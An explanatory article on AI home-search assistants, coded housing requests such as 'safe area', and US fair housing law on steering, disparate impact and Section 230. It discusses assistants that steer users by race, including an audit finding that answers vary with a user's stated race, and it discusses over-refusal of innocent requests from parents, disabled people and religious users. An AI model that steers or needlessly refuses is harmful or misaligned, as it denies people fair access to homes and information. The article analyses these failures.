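# Training AI assistants to recognize coded requests that target protected classes

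## What is a coded request?

A coded request is a request, in neutral words, to seek, avoid or exclude people of a particular race, religion, family status or other group the law protects. Real estate agents have heard such requests for decades, and AI assistants now receive them too because people have begun using them to look for homes. Coded requests are hard to recognize because nearly every phrase that can serve as code also has an ordinary meaning, which is usually what the person intends.

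Three people might send an AI assistant the same request, "find me a safe, family-friendly area", for different reasons. A parent of two wants slow traffic, a playground and a decent school within walking distance. A buyer wants to avoid Black neighbors but has learned not to say so. A landlord with a vacant apartment wants to see how the assistant describes such places, and pastes the description into an advertisement, where some readers will take it as a hint about who is welcome. The assistant may have other evidence of what the sender means, such as earlier messages or the product it runs in, but often it has only the one line.

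A *protected class* is a group that shares a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The protected traits vary from place to place. In the United States, the main statute against housing discrimination is the Fair Housing Act of 1968. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven traits that Congress wrote into the act between 1968 and 1988: race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status, which roughly means having children at home.

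A *proxy* is a neutral-looking feature or phrase that correlates with a protected class and can stand in for it. ZIP codes are the usual American example, because segregation has made many of them a fair guide to residents' race. Distance to a mosque can similarly be a proxy for religion. A proxy can affect an answer even when the person asking has no bad intent. In a coded request, however, the person deliberately picks neutral words because of the group they stand for.

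An *ambiguous phrase* is wording, such as "safe area", that some people use as code and most use literally. These phrases tend to describe qualities that property listings don't record. Samad and colleagues tested language models with home-seeker profiles. Two profiles covered only plain matters such as bedrooms, commuting time and budget, while two others had subjective wishes such as safety, walkability and community. An assistant can look up the number of bedrooms, but it has to supply its own meaning for "community", and that meaning can be discriminatory.

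Some requests name the group outright. Zillow, the American listings company, gives "predominantly Hispanic areas" and neighborhoods "away from families" as examples of what its app inside ChatGPT should not answer. But mentioning a protected trait does not prove that the user wants to discriminate. A wheelchair user has to refer to her disability when she asks for a step-free entrance. Zillow's test queries include direct violations such as "white neighborhoods" and "subtler cases" such as listings with accessible features for people with mobility impairments. A list of forbidden words would block the wheelchair user and let through a buyer who uses "safe area" as code. Recruiters have the same problem with "recent graduate" and "cultural fit".

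### Two failures, and the cost of avoiding them

An assistant can fail by carrying out a user's discriminatory wish. For example, a home buyer asks for a safe area and rejects the first suggestions with a remark about the sort of people who live there, and the assistant returns a list of whiter areas. *AI Is Changing Home Buying and Renting* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned of a similar problem. It said that housing tools that do not recognize problematic search terms could lead to discrimination. Directing home seekers toward or away from places because of a protected trait, either their own or the residents', is called *steering*. Steering long predates software, and American law has its own test for it.

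The other failure is when the assistant reads a protected trait into an innocent request. The trait may be the user's own, as when a woman mentions that she is Black, asks for somewhere walkable near her office, and gets a list of mostly Black neighborhoods that a white colleague with the same commute would not have got. Samad and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organization, audited seven models and concluded that a model may interpret the same housing preference differently depending on the user's race. The assistant can also associate the wording of a request with a protected trait. If much of a model's training text calls white suburbs "safe" and Black districts "rough", the parent of two may receive the same list the second buyer hoped for and have no way of knowing it.

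So better detection of intent can solve only part of the problem. An assistant that could identify every prejudiced user would still fail the parent if it judged a neighborhood's safety by who lives there.

Requests of this kind are easy to find in ordinary use. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ChatGPT helped persuade one couple to move to Ardmore from Mexico* (2026) describes a couple who asked ChatGPT for a quiet, walkable, dog-friendly place in Pennsylvania with good transit, cafes and a strong sense of community. ChatGPT suggested three places, and the couple moved to one of them in August 2026. Another couple, new to the region, asked Claude to compare Philadelphia's suburbs with towns they knew around Minneapolis. Neither request has anything to do with a protected trait, but each leaves the assistant to decide what makes a strong community or which similarities between towns matter,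 and the assistant could count the make-up of the population as one of those similarities.

Declining every request that sounds discriminatory leads to *over-refusal*, which means declining legitimate requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one in fifty people who ask for a "safe area" means it as code. An assistant that refuses the phrase turns away forty-nine people who meant nothing wrong in order to stop one, who can try other words. Some of the forty-nine will also notice that the refusal implies they are bigoted.

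Refusing these requests can do the most harm to the people the law is meant to protect. Parents have more reason than most to mention children, disabled people to mention access, and observant Jews or Muslims to ask what is within walking distance of a synagogue or mosque. Refusing requests for "safe" areas also doesn't stop an assistant from steering people who ask for "walkable" ones. Zillow describes a milder approach for its own app, in which ChatGPT tells the user about the fair housing problem and suggests a compliant way to rephrase. Whether that serves people better than a refusal depends on the results of the rephrased question.

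### Who stands to lose

An assistant can fail to give the user a useful answer openly, by refusing, or without the user noticing, by leaving out places they would have liked. The unnoticed omission is probably more serious. The couple who moved from Mexico also watched local agents' videos, read reviews and spoke to property managers, but they did so after ChatGPT had narrowed a whole state to three places.

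The *operator* is the business that deploys an assistant in its product and sets its instructions. Zillow says its app inside ChatGPT gives ChatGPT guidance on fair housing, then checks whatever ChatGPT sends when it calls the app, partly with a "Fair Housing Classifier", a program that detects possible steering. ChatGPT writes the neighborhood descriptions, and Zillow runs those through the classifier too before anyone sees them. Because Zillow checks ChatGPT's version of the request, it may find nothing if the revealing remark about the neighbors was in an earlier message and ChatGPT didn't pass it along.

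Operators can lose money by refusing harmless requests or by answering discriminatory ones. Zillow earns most of its revenue when shoppers connect with its partner agents and its mortgage business, according to *Zillow CEO's reality check on AI agents* (Bishop, 2026). It can therefore lose a customer through a needless refusal, while a discriminatory answer could bring legal trouble for the company and embarrassment for the agents. Zillow's vice president of product described these safeguards to a House committee in *Written Testimony of Nicholas Stevens* (Stevens, 2025), where he also asked for a single national framework for AI rules. Zillow describes its protections in detail and concedes that no AI system is completely foolproof, but it is an interested party.

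*Third parties* are people outside the conversation who are affected by an answer. When assistants keep leaving a neighborhood out of their answers, its residents lose potential buyers and neighbors. Applicants put off by the landlord's advertisement lose a chance at a home. Third parties have the most to lose but are the least able to object because they never see the exchange.

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 housing discrimination complaints that private fair housing groups and the Justice Department processed in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. More than 55 percent concerned disability. The count includes complaints whether or not software was involved, but omits those made to the federal housing department and to state and local agencies, whose data the Alliance could not obtain. The Alliance warns against taking the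 drop as a sign of less discrimination. People also report only the discrimination they notice, and someone left off an AI assistant's shortlist has very little evidence of it.

### Where assistants now stand between people and homes

Most of these products are about a year old or newer. Zillow launched its app in ChatGPT in October 2025. It was the only real estate app in ChatGPT at the time, and Zillow said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. A user who types "Zillow" and a request sees listings, photos and maps in the chat, then goes to Zillow's site to book a tour or speak to an agent. RentCafe's *Your happy place is just a conversation away* (2026) announced a similar app for renters on April 30.

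Apartments.com followed in early August with an app that goes further, letting renters message a property manager and book a tour without leaving ChatGPT. CoStar Group's *OpenAI Features Apartments.com in GPT-6 Astra Apartment-Hunting Demo* (2026) reports that traffic from ChatGPT to Apartments.com, which CoStar owns, had grown by nearly 40 percent by September 8, but does not give the starting level.

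The listing sites have also put assistants on their own pages:

| Service | Assistant | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow | An assistant for renters' questions, then AI Mode | Announced October 28, 2025; AI Mode open to all signed-in users by November 2026 |
| RentCafe | Ren | 15 cities from April 2026, with a national release in preparation that August |
| Apartments.com | Apartments.com Ai | June 2026 |
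| Zumper | Zoe | In use by October 2026 |

The Zillow dates come from Zillow (2025) and Sanders (2026), in *Zillow Group Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. CoStar Group presented Apartments.com Ai as a replacement for traditional search filters. A site can choose not to offer a filter for "good neighbors", but people can ask a chatbot for anything they can put into words. Zumper's Zoe, for example, answers questions about the surrounding neighborhood as well as the apartment, according to SmarterArticles' *Rental Chatbots Get It Wrong* (2026), which draws on a local newspaper report by Angela Swartz.

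Landlords also use AI assistants. Essex Property Trust's agent, Eva, greets prospective renters on the websites of its California apartment complexes, according to SmarterArticles. Swartz (2026) observes in *How AI is changing the apartment search* that renters can now ask questions, get suggestions and schedule a tour largely without talking to a person. EliseAI, which supplies chatbots to landlords, serves the owners of about 2.5 million apartments, according to a Times figure cited in Xataka On's *Some Americans Can't Talk to Their Landlords*, though that figure may be out of date. The operator of these chatbots is the landlord or its agent, so the business that sets the instructions also decides who gets the apartment.

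Estimates of how many people search this way vary widely. In a Bankrate survey, almost 60 percent of home buyers had used AI in the past year, and almost 80 percent in Gen Z, according to KTRH's *Almost 60 Percent of Home Buyers Have Used AI* (2026). GAAR's *AI Becomes Early Step in Homebuying Journey* reports Bank of America's finding that 20 percent of prospective buyers and current homeowners had used AI tools for homebuying research, and 32 percent of Gen Z. Much of the gap is probably due to Bank of America's inclusion of current homeowners, many of whom are not looking for a home. Among Americans overall, LendingTree found that home search sites and apps remain the most-used housing technology, at 34 percent.

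People who use the assistants appear to act on what they find. RentCafe told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people who use Ren are 50 percent more likely to contact a property manager than people who use its traditional search, and Apartments.com said that users of its chatbot request 144 percent more tours. These are the companies' own numbers, and renters who are more eager to move may be more likely to try the new tool. Yet the share of Americans who trust AI to help find a home fell from 30 percent in 2025 to 16 percent in 2026, according to Cotality, a property data company. Zillow's chief executive, Jeremy Wacksman, said in November 2026 that most people will not want AI agents to do their house hunting for them. He may well be right, but an assistant can still influence where somebody lives by drawing up the first list of homes.

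## When is an answer about a neighborhood illegal steering in the United States?

Under federal law, an answer about a neighborhood is illegal steering when a protected trait is the reason for it. An agent may tell home buyers about burglaries and test scores, but may not tell only the white buyers or dwell on the burglaries because Black families live nearby. Courts developed these rules for people, whose reasons a jury can infer from what they said and did. No court appears to have applied the rules to a language model, and some of them are poorly suited to one.

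### The statute and the four examples

Steering cases usually rest on two parts of the Fair Housing Act. One is section 804(a), in GovInfo's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, which makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent someone a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" it, because of a trait the Act protects. Disability is the exception and is covered by section 804(f). Steering counts as making a home unavailable because people can't buy a house that their agent has kept from them.

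Section 804(c) prohibits making, printing or publishing a statement or advertisement about the sale or rental of a home that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on a protected trait, including disability (Justia, *2014 US Code*, 2014).

Intent matters less under 804(c) than under 804(a). In a steering case under 804(a), the plaintiff must show that a protected trait was the reason for what the agent did. Under 804(c), courts ask how an ordinary reader or listener would understand the words. In *Jancik v. HUD* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld a finding against an Illinois landlord who had advertised for a "mature person", without requiring proof that he meant to discriminate. That makes 804(c) easier to apply to a chatbot, whose motives are hard to establish. But 804(c) applies only to statements about the sale or rental of a home, so it probably covers a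 remark beside a listing but may not cover a general conversation about suburbs.

The Act never uses the word "steering". The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act, defined the practice in a regulation, 24 CFR 100.70. Paragraph (a), in HUD's *Other prohibited sale and rental conduct* (2014), makes it unlawful to restrict a person's choice of home "by word or conduct" because of a protected trait, so as to perpetuate segregated housing patterns or to discourage or obstruct choices in a neighborhood. Paragraph (c) gives four examples, which HUD (2026) repeated in a letter to the real estate industry on April 24, 2026. An assistant could do something similar in each case:

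| Example in the regulation | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Discouraging someone from a home because of their race, or the race of people in the neighborhood | Drop a suburb from the list once the user mentions that she is Black |
| Exaggerating a neighborhood's drawbacks, or not mentioning its attractions, because of race | Call one district "gritty" and another "lively" when their crime rates are the same |
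| Telling someone they would not be comfortable or compatible with the residents | Tell a Muslim family that they would "fit in better" elsewhere |
| Assigning someone to a particular section of a community | Offer Black applicants apartments in only one building of a complex |

The first example covers the residents' race as well as the home seeker's, so an agent who warns every client away from a district because Black people live there is still steering.

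### Who may sue, and what they must show

The Supreme Court's two main steering cases are about who may sue. In *Gladstone, Realtors v. Village of Bellwood* (1979), a Chicago suburb and some of its residents accused two real estate firms of steering Black buyers to one integrated part of the village and white buyers elsewhere. The Court held that the village could sue because steering could damage its housing market and tax base. Residents of the targeted area could also sue because they stood to lose the benefits of living in an integrated neighborhood.

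Lawyers still take their definition of steering from the Court's opinion in *Gladstone*, which describes it as directing buyers interested in "equivalent properties to different areas according to their race". The Court did not decide whether the firms had done this. The case matters for AI assistants mainly because it means that people outside the conversation can have a claim. Residents of a neighborhood that a chatbot keeps leaving out could in principle sue, if they could find out about the omissions and show that these had hurt them.

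In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a fair housing group had sent a Black tester and a white tester to ask about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. This was a *paired test*, which compares how two inquirers who differ only in one protected trait are treated. According to the complaint, the company told the Black tester that nothing was vacant but told the white tester that apartments were available. The Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she had never wanted an apartment, because Section 804(d) forbids lying about vacancies because of race and the company had allegedly lied to her. The white tester had heard the truth, so he could not sue on that ground.

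The Court also let the fair housing group sue, because the alleged steering had disrupted its counseling work and drained its resources. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about abortion pills, the Court called *Havens* unusual and declined to extend it. An organization can no longer count on being allowed to sue merely because it spent money opposing what a defendant did.

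Testing a chatbot is much cheaper than sending people to rental offices, but *Havens* may not help the testers much. Suppose a tester tells an assistant that she is Black, asks for walkable suburbs and gets a different list than a white tester who makes the same request. Because nobody has lied to her about a vacancy, she would probably need a claim under 804(a) or 804(c), and would have to explain how the list harmed her when she was not looking for a home. Actual home seekers would not have that problem, but they rarely see the lists that other people get.

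Lower courts have said more about intent. In *Heights Community Congress v. Hilltop Realty*, a community group in Ohio sued a real estate company over its agents' conduct. HUD cites the trial court's 1983 decision to show that judges look for the "requisite intent" in steering claims, and quotes the trial judge's view that an accurate answer to a home seeker's question "aids the person in making a housing choice". An appeals court affirmed the decision in part and reversed it in part, and HUD picked these passages to support its own argument. An agent can still steer with true statements by making them only to buyers of one race.

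*Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi* (1990), a suit by the same Chicago suburb against another broker, has the clearest statement about equal treatment. Judge Richard Posner wrote for the appeals court that steering implies treating buyers or testers of different races differently. A broker who sends all customers to one neighborhood, whatever their race, is not guilty of steering. Steering is a form of *disparate treatment*, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected trait.

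Posner's test and HUD's first example can conflict. A broker who sends everyone away from Black neighborhoods treats all customers alike, so this isn't steering on a literal reading of Posner's sentence, but it is under the regulation because the residents' race is the reason. HUD accepts in its letter that an intent to direct clients by the "prevailing racial characteristics of a neighborhood" can make a statement unlawful. An assistant that gives users of every race the same list could therefore still be steering if it chose the places based on who lives in them.

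### HUD's letter on crime and schools

Before the letter, trade publications had told agents to avoid both subjects, and several listing sites had removed their crime data. But *HUD Delivers Rebuke to NAR on School and Crime Data Sharing* (Meenan, 2026) reports that HUD's secretary, Scott Turner, said at his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025 that it was wrong to hide crime from a potential buyer or renter.

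In the letter, Craig Trainor, HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, told the industry that agents do not break the Act merely by discussing crime or schools. They may discuss these topics if they treat clients consistently and have no discriminatory intent. The letter is about agents, brokers and listing services, and does not mention AI.

Trainor argues that acting "because of" race, the wording used in the statute and the regulation, means making an intentional choice in which race plays some part. He says an agent who tells a client about crime makes no such choice if the agent would tell any other client the same. Extending Posner's example, he argues that a broker who directs all customers toward low-crime areas with good schools is treating the races equally.

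This is a fairly conventional reading of 804(a), but some of its support is thin. Trainor takes his definition of "because of" from Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case about a whistleblower at a bank. The Court, however, ruled that the whistleblower did not have to prove retaliatory intent. Trainor also applies the intent requirement to 804(c), although cases such as *Jancik* weigh against doing so. He also leaves out the clause about perpetuating segregated housing patterns when he quotes HUD's regulation. The omission does not defeat his argument, because the words "because of race" still govern the sentence without that clause, but it removes the harm that the regulation describes.

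Trainor argues under the First Amendment that a ban on discussing schools or crime would restrict speech because of its content. Courts usually strike down such restrictions unless the government has a compelling reason and uses narrow means. He relies on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to give speech less protection just because the speakers were professionals. Congress also wrote in the Fair Housing Act that it provides for fair housing "within constitutional limitations". Trainor therefore concludes that the Act should not be read as banning these subjects.

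The First Amendment argument is strong against a total ban. In 1977 the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey town's ban on "For Sale" signs, meant to slow white flight, partly because it kept truthful information from home buyers. The argument is much weaker as a defense of steering. In *NIFLA* the Court left room for rules on professional conduct that restrict speech only incidentally, and an agent who uses true crime figures to divide clients by race is doing what the Fair Housing Act forbids. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), an appeals court rejected the newspaper's First Amendment objection to a suit under section 804(c) over its housing advertisements.

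It is also uncertain whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as it does a real estate agent's. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. Operators can also argue that users have a right to receive information. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either argument.

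Trainor also argues that agents owe clients a duty to share useful nonracial information, and that "fair housing" includes safe and decent housing. On this view, an agent who refuses to talk about safety fails the client and gains no legal protection. An operator could make the same argument about a chatbot that refuses every question about crime, although a software company does not necessarily owe its users an agent's duties.

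HUD can enforce its reading on the agencies and groups it funds. In the letter, it told state and local agencies in its funding program not to find discrimination where real estate agents give crime and school data equally and consistently, or truthfully answer nonracial questions on these topics. It also told private fair housing groups not to spend federal money on complaints about such conduct. Judges are free to disagree with the letter. HUD (2026) itself noted, in a proposed rule on a different part of fair housing law, that since *Loper Bright* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute.

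### The replies

The National Association of Realtors accepted HUD's main point and warned that some courts have treated "racially-coded comments" on these subjects as a sign that an agent meant to discriminate. It advised agents to give all clients the same kind of information and to leave out personal opinion and hearsay. In a longer statement, *HUD Issues Dear Colleague Letter on School and Crime Data*, the association said it had encouraged members since the 1980s to share objective facts from reliable third parties.

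HUD had a fair complaint about the National Association of Realtors' (NAR) guidance on crime and school data. According to BAM's *HUD Says NAR's 'Misguided Advice' on Crime and School Data Leaves Homebuyers*, NAR has added a note to a 2020 article, admitting that it wrongly described the Fair Housing Act and NAR's own code of ethics as prohibiting agents from discussing crime data or school quality.

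HUD and the association agree more than the tone of the letter suggests. HUD is right that the subject of a conversation doesn't make it unlawful, and the association is right that an agent's choice of words can reveal the motive behind the conversation. An agent who shows a white couple a table of burglary rates has given them data, but if the agent adds that the area "has changed a lot, if you know what I mean", a jury may conclude that the remark was about race.

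Lawyers for the industry read the letter cautiously. Urbance (2026), in *Our Response to HUD's Fair Housing Letter on School and Crime Information*, tells Illinois agents that the letter effectively changes nothing about how they should talk to clients. The law firm Cooley, in *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition*, stresses that intentional discrimination remains illegal. Virginia Realtors' *New HUD Guidance on School and Crime Data* (2026) reminds agents that the letter does not change state law, which may be stricter.

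This advice is hard for AI assistants to follow because they mostly produce commentary. A chatbot does roughly what HUD and the Realtors' association both approve if it reports 12 burglaries per 1,000 homes, names the police department that counted them and would tell anyone the same. If it calls the same district "a bit rough but improving," it is giving an unsourced opinion, perhaps drawn from thousands of other people's opinions. That isn't automatically illegal, but the association tells its members to avoid such remarks, and an assistant can make them to many people in a day.

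Fair housing groups had earlier advised agents to be more cautious. HUD complains in its letter that the National Fair Housing Alliance told agents in 2019 to avoid crime and school data reports. No major group appears to have published a point-by-point answer to the letter. The groups have instead opposed HUD's broader policy change, especially its plan to drop the rules on unintentional discrimination, and have fought to keep their funding.

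Funding affects whether anyone will enforce the law on steering. In August 2026 a federal judge blocked a HUD plan that would have defunded more than 100 private enforcement groups, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026). *The Fight for Fair Housing* (Osadebe and Heenan, 2026) says that HUD's fair housing office has lost about half its investigators and that internal memos have in practice closed it to many complaints about race and national origin. HUD fired Osadebe and Heenan, both lawyers, after they went to Congress as whistleblowers, so their account is one side of a dispute. If they are right, a steering claim against an AI company is more likely to come from a private group, a home seeker or a state than from HUD.

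### Harm that nobody intended

Much of what could go wrong with an assistant, such as a learned habit of calling white suburbs "safe", involves no intent to discriminate. The best-fitting legal theory is *disparate impact*, which means unjustified harm to a protected class from a neutral practice, whatever the intent.

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted that people can bring disparate impact claims over housing. The plaintiff argued that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black city neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Court said that a plaintiff who shows a statistical gap must also identify a policy and show that it caused the gap.

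HUD set out a test for these cases in 2013. The plaintiff must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that purpose. HUD rewrote the test in 2020, but a court blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD restored the old one in 2023.

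To see how the test might apply to an assistant, suppose a listing site's chatbot treats "safe" as "in the quarter of districts with the fewest police reports". Its lists leave out most of a city's Black neighborhoods, and residents sue. The site replies that users asked about safety and police reports are the best measure it has. The residents answer that street-level figures for violent crime would be more informative and exclude fewer places. Their argument at this last step would be reasonable. The first step is harder, because they have to show that one identifiable rule caused the pattern, and the chatbot words its answers differently every time. Since *Dwivedi* treats steering as disparate treatment, they might also do better to describe the harm as something else.

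In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact test and leave the matter to the courts. HUD did not argue that the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling was wrong, and it said the repeal would not change anyone's rights or obligations.

Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, agrees that claims would survive but expects them to become harder to win. Courts in different parts of the country would apply their own precedents, cases would take longer, and lawyers might turn down clients who cannot pay. This prediction is sensible because, although judges had disparate impact tests before 2013, a shared test makes it easier to tell in advance whether a case is worth bringing. A coalition asked HUD to keep the rule (National Fair Housing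 Alliance, *174 National, State, and Local Organizations Demand HUD Preserves Key Rule*, 2026).

In August, HUD (2026) added a supplement proposing to remove disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a different statute that applies to recipients of federal money. Some readers may mistake this proposal for the final rule. The change would affect a public housing authority that used a chatbot with HUD funds, but not a private listing site that received none.

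HUD had not finalized the repeal of its disparate impact rule by early December 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Reconstructing Opportunity* (2026), dated December 8, still describes the repeal as something HUD "has proposed", so Urbance's note to Illinois agents that the rule "has been set aside for now" was premature. Even so, HUD has largely stopped using disparate impact theory. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the department now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination. Private plaintiffs can still rely on *Inclusive Communities*, which only the Supreme Court or Congress can override.

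### When the buyer is the one who discriminates

The Fair Housing Act does not regulate a buyer's reasons for choosing a home. A man who refuses to live near Muslims does not violate section 804 by buying a house elsewhere. The usual advice to agents is that they may not help him do this. Urbance explains this through an agent's duty to follow a client's *lawful* directions, which do not include a direction to discriminate willfully against a protected class.

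The courts have left the question more open than that lawyer's advice suggests. If the man asks outright for areas with few Muslims and the agent obliges, the agent has not kept him from any home he wanted. If the agent would do the same for clients of any religion, then on Posner's reasoning the agent is not treating clients differently either. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether an agent who simply carries out a client's own prejudice has steered that client.

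The arguments for liability are stronger in practice. The agent has picked homes by the residents' religion, which is close to HUD's first example, and has helped to keep the area segregated, the harm the regulation describes. The agent also has to tell the client something, and a statement like "You'll like this street, there are no Muslims" indicates a religious preference to any ordinary listener, so it risks breaking 804(c) no matter who raised the subject. Under *Gladstone*, people other than the satisfied client can sue. A prudent agent will refuse such requests, and the operator of an assistant should too.

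A coded request is different because the agent may not recognize it. A buyer might say "safe area" and mean "white area". An agent who misses the code and answers with crime figures, as for any other client, has not acted because of race. If the agent understands the code and picks white areas, the agent is choosing by race. HUD's letter suggests that an agent who understands the code but gives the same crime figures every client gets is also acting lawfully, because the agent has treated clients alike and added nothing about race.

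Under the law, how an assistant selects places matters most, and the assistant does not have to infer a user's unstated motives. The safest course is to select places the same way for the prejudiced buyer as for the parent of two. Detecting coded requests is still useful, particularly when the user makes the racial meaning plain in a later message. But an operator that detects a racial request and then fulfills it is in a worse position than one that never noticed, because its own records may show that it knew.

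### Can software discriminate "because of" race?

Lawyers prove a human agent's intent from remarks, emails and differences in treatment. Differences in treatment are easy to test for in a language model, because anyone can send it the same request twice, change only the user's stated race and compare the answers. The audit by Samad and colleagues suggests that the answers can differ. If they differ consistently, the stated race caused the difference.

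It is an open question whether that is enough for disparate treatment. Plaintiffs could cite *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), in which a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that an openly sex-based policy is disparate treatment even if the employer means well. Plaintiffs could argue by analogy that a system that sorts users by race treats them differently because of race, even if nobody meant them harm.

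The operator would reply that Johnson Controls had adopted a policy, whereas nobody at its own company decided that the chatbot should use race. On the view that Trainor takes from Alito, the trait must play some role in the actor's thinking, and it isn't clear whose thinking counts here. Evidence that the operator knew the chatbot was using race would help the plaintiff but might not settle the case. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Court distinguished acting because of a harmful effect from acting in spite of it. A company that keeps the product running after seeing its own test results will claim that it acted in spite of the effect.

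### Who would be liable?

A claim over a chatbot's answer would have to be against a business, because a chatbot is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. Section 804 lists unlawful acts without limiting them to agents and landlords, and courts have applied 804(c) to newspapers that neither owned nor sold the homes in their advertisements.

The easiest case is a landlord's own chatbot, such as the one Essex Property Trust uses to greet prospective renters. The landlord controls the apartments, so if its chatbot tells families with children that there are no vacancies, the landlord has made homes unavailable to them, just as if a leasing clerk had said it. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the ordinary rules on an employer's responsibility for its employees and agents apply under the Fair Housing Act. Those rules developed for human agents, but a landlord would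 have trouble persuading a judge that it isn't liable because it used a program instead of a clerk.

Companies that supply the software are further removed from the final decision. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* (2023), a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed Fair Housing Act claims to proceed against a company whose scores helped landlords screen tenants, although the landlords made the final decisions. The company later settled, so there was no final ruling on its liability. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a California judge let job applicants pursue a hiring-software company on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Both were early trial-court rulings about software that helped reject particular applicants.

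The law is least clear for general-purpose assistants. When ChatGPT or Claude suggests three suburbs to someone who isn't asking about a particular listing, the developer has no homes to offer or withhold, and the user can look elsewhere. A court might decide that such advice is too remote from any sale to make a home "unavailable". It might equally treat the assistant like an agent who leaves out a neighborhood, particularly if the user can also see listings and book a tour in the same conversation. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

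### Section 230 and generated text

Online companies have a defense that real estate agents lack. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the provider of an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that *someone else* provided. In 2008 a federal appeals court relied on it to dismiss a suit against Craigslist over housing advertisements with phrases such as "no minorities". Users had written the advertisements, so any claim was against them rather than Craigslist.

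The same year, another appeals court decided *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose what they would accept in a roommate. It then used the answers to filter search results. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the questions or the filtering, because the site had helped to develop the allegedly illegal content. Section 230 did protect the site for what users wrote in an open "additional comments" box.

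The judges contrasted the site with an ordinary search engine. If someone searches for a "white roommate", they reasoned, the search engine has not contributed to anything unlawful in that person's conduct. A developer could compare its assistant to that search engine, arguing that the user typed the discriminatory request and the tool only responded. The comparison works best when the assistant quotes an existing listing word for word. It fails when the assistant interprets "nice neighbors", chooses five districts and writes a paragraph about each, because no one else wrote those paragraphs.

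Most legal reasoning so far suggests that Section 230 does not protect generated text. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and a company whose model writes the sentences would seem to qualify. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would not be protected, though such remarks are not binding. Developers can argue that a model's words derive from other people's text and from the user's prompt. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output, in housing or elsewhere.

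Section 230 is also harder to apply to products that combine two companies' work. In Zillow's app, ChatGPT writes the neighborhood descriptions, and Zillow supplies listings, guidance and a check on the text. If a description steers someone, Zillow might argue that Section 230 protects it because the description came from "another" content provider, OpenAI. A plaintiff would answer that Zillow's instructions and data helped shape the description, as the mandatory questions did on Roommates.com. Zillow's fair housing check should count in its favor, because Congress wrote Section 230 partly so that companies could screen content without becoming liable for what they missed.

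Even if a company loses the protection of Section 230, the plaintiff still has to prove a violation of the Fair Housing Act. In the Roommates.com case, the same appeals court held in 2012 that the Act does not apply to the choice of a roommate, and the site won after about eight years of litigation.

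## What do "family-friendly", "safe area" and "near a mosque" ask for?

Taken literally, "family-friendly" means good for children, "safe area" means a place with little crime, and "near a mosque" means within walking distance of prayers. To tell whether the speaker also has a preference about who the neighbors are, it helps to know whether they want to be near a group or away from it, whether they are looking for a home or offering one, and whether their words describe a place or the people who live there.

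### HUD's memorandum and Zillow's labels

People argued about such phrases long before there were chatbots. HUD's guidelines, *Fair Housing Advertising* (1989), listed words that could point to discrimination in a housing advertisement. Some were blatant, such as "white private home". Others, including "exclusive", "private" and "traditional", were "catch words" that advertisers should avoid in a discriminatory context. In 1994 the Los Angeles Times' *Information or Bias* described a fair housing council in the San Fernando Valley that took the guidelines much further and objected to "tranquil setting".

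In *Guidance Regarding Advertisements Under §804(c) of the Fair Housing Act* (1995), Roberta Achtenberg, then HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, told HUD's staff which complaints about advertisements to accept. She wrote that people, usually outside HUD, had stretched the guidelines to cover unreasonable cases. She generally accepted words that describe a building, a service or a street, and rejected words that express a preference for or against people with a protected trait.

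Zillow later wrote similar rules for conversations with AI. *FairHome* (Bagalkotkar, Karmakar and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 75,000 examples of housing queries and answers, which the company used to train a classifier. Annotators labeled examples as compliant or non-compliant, following guidelines from legal experts.

| Trait | HUD's memorandum accepts | HUD's memorandum rejects | Zillow's annotators passed | Zillow's annotators failed |
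|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | "apartment complex with chapel", "kosher meals available" | "no Jews", "Christian home" | "buddhist style architecture homes" | "homes in vibrant Christian communities" |
| Familial status | "family room", "quiet streets" | A preference for adults, couples or singles | "neighborhood that's great for families" | Apartments for "individuals or couples without children" |
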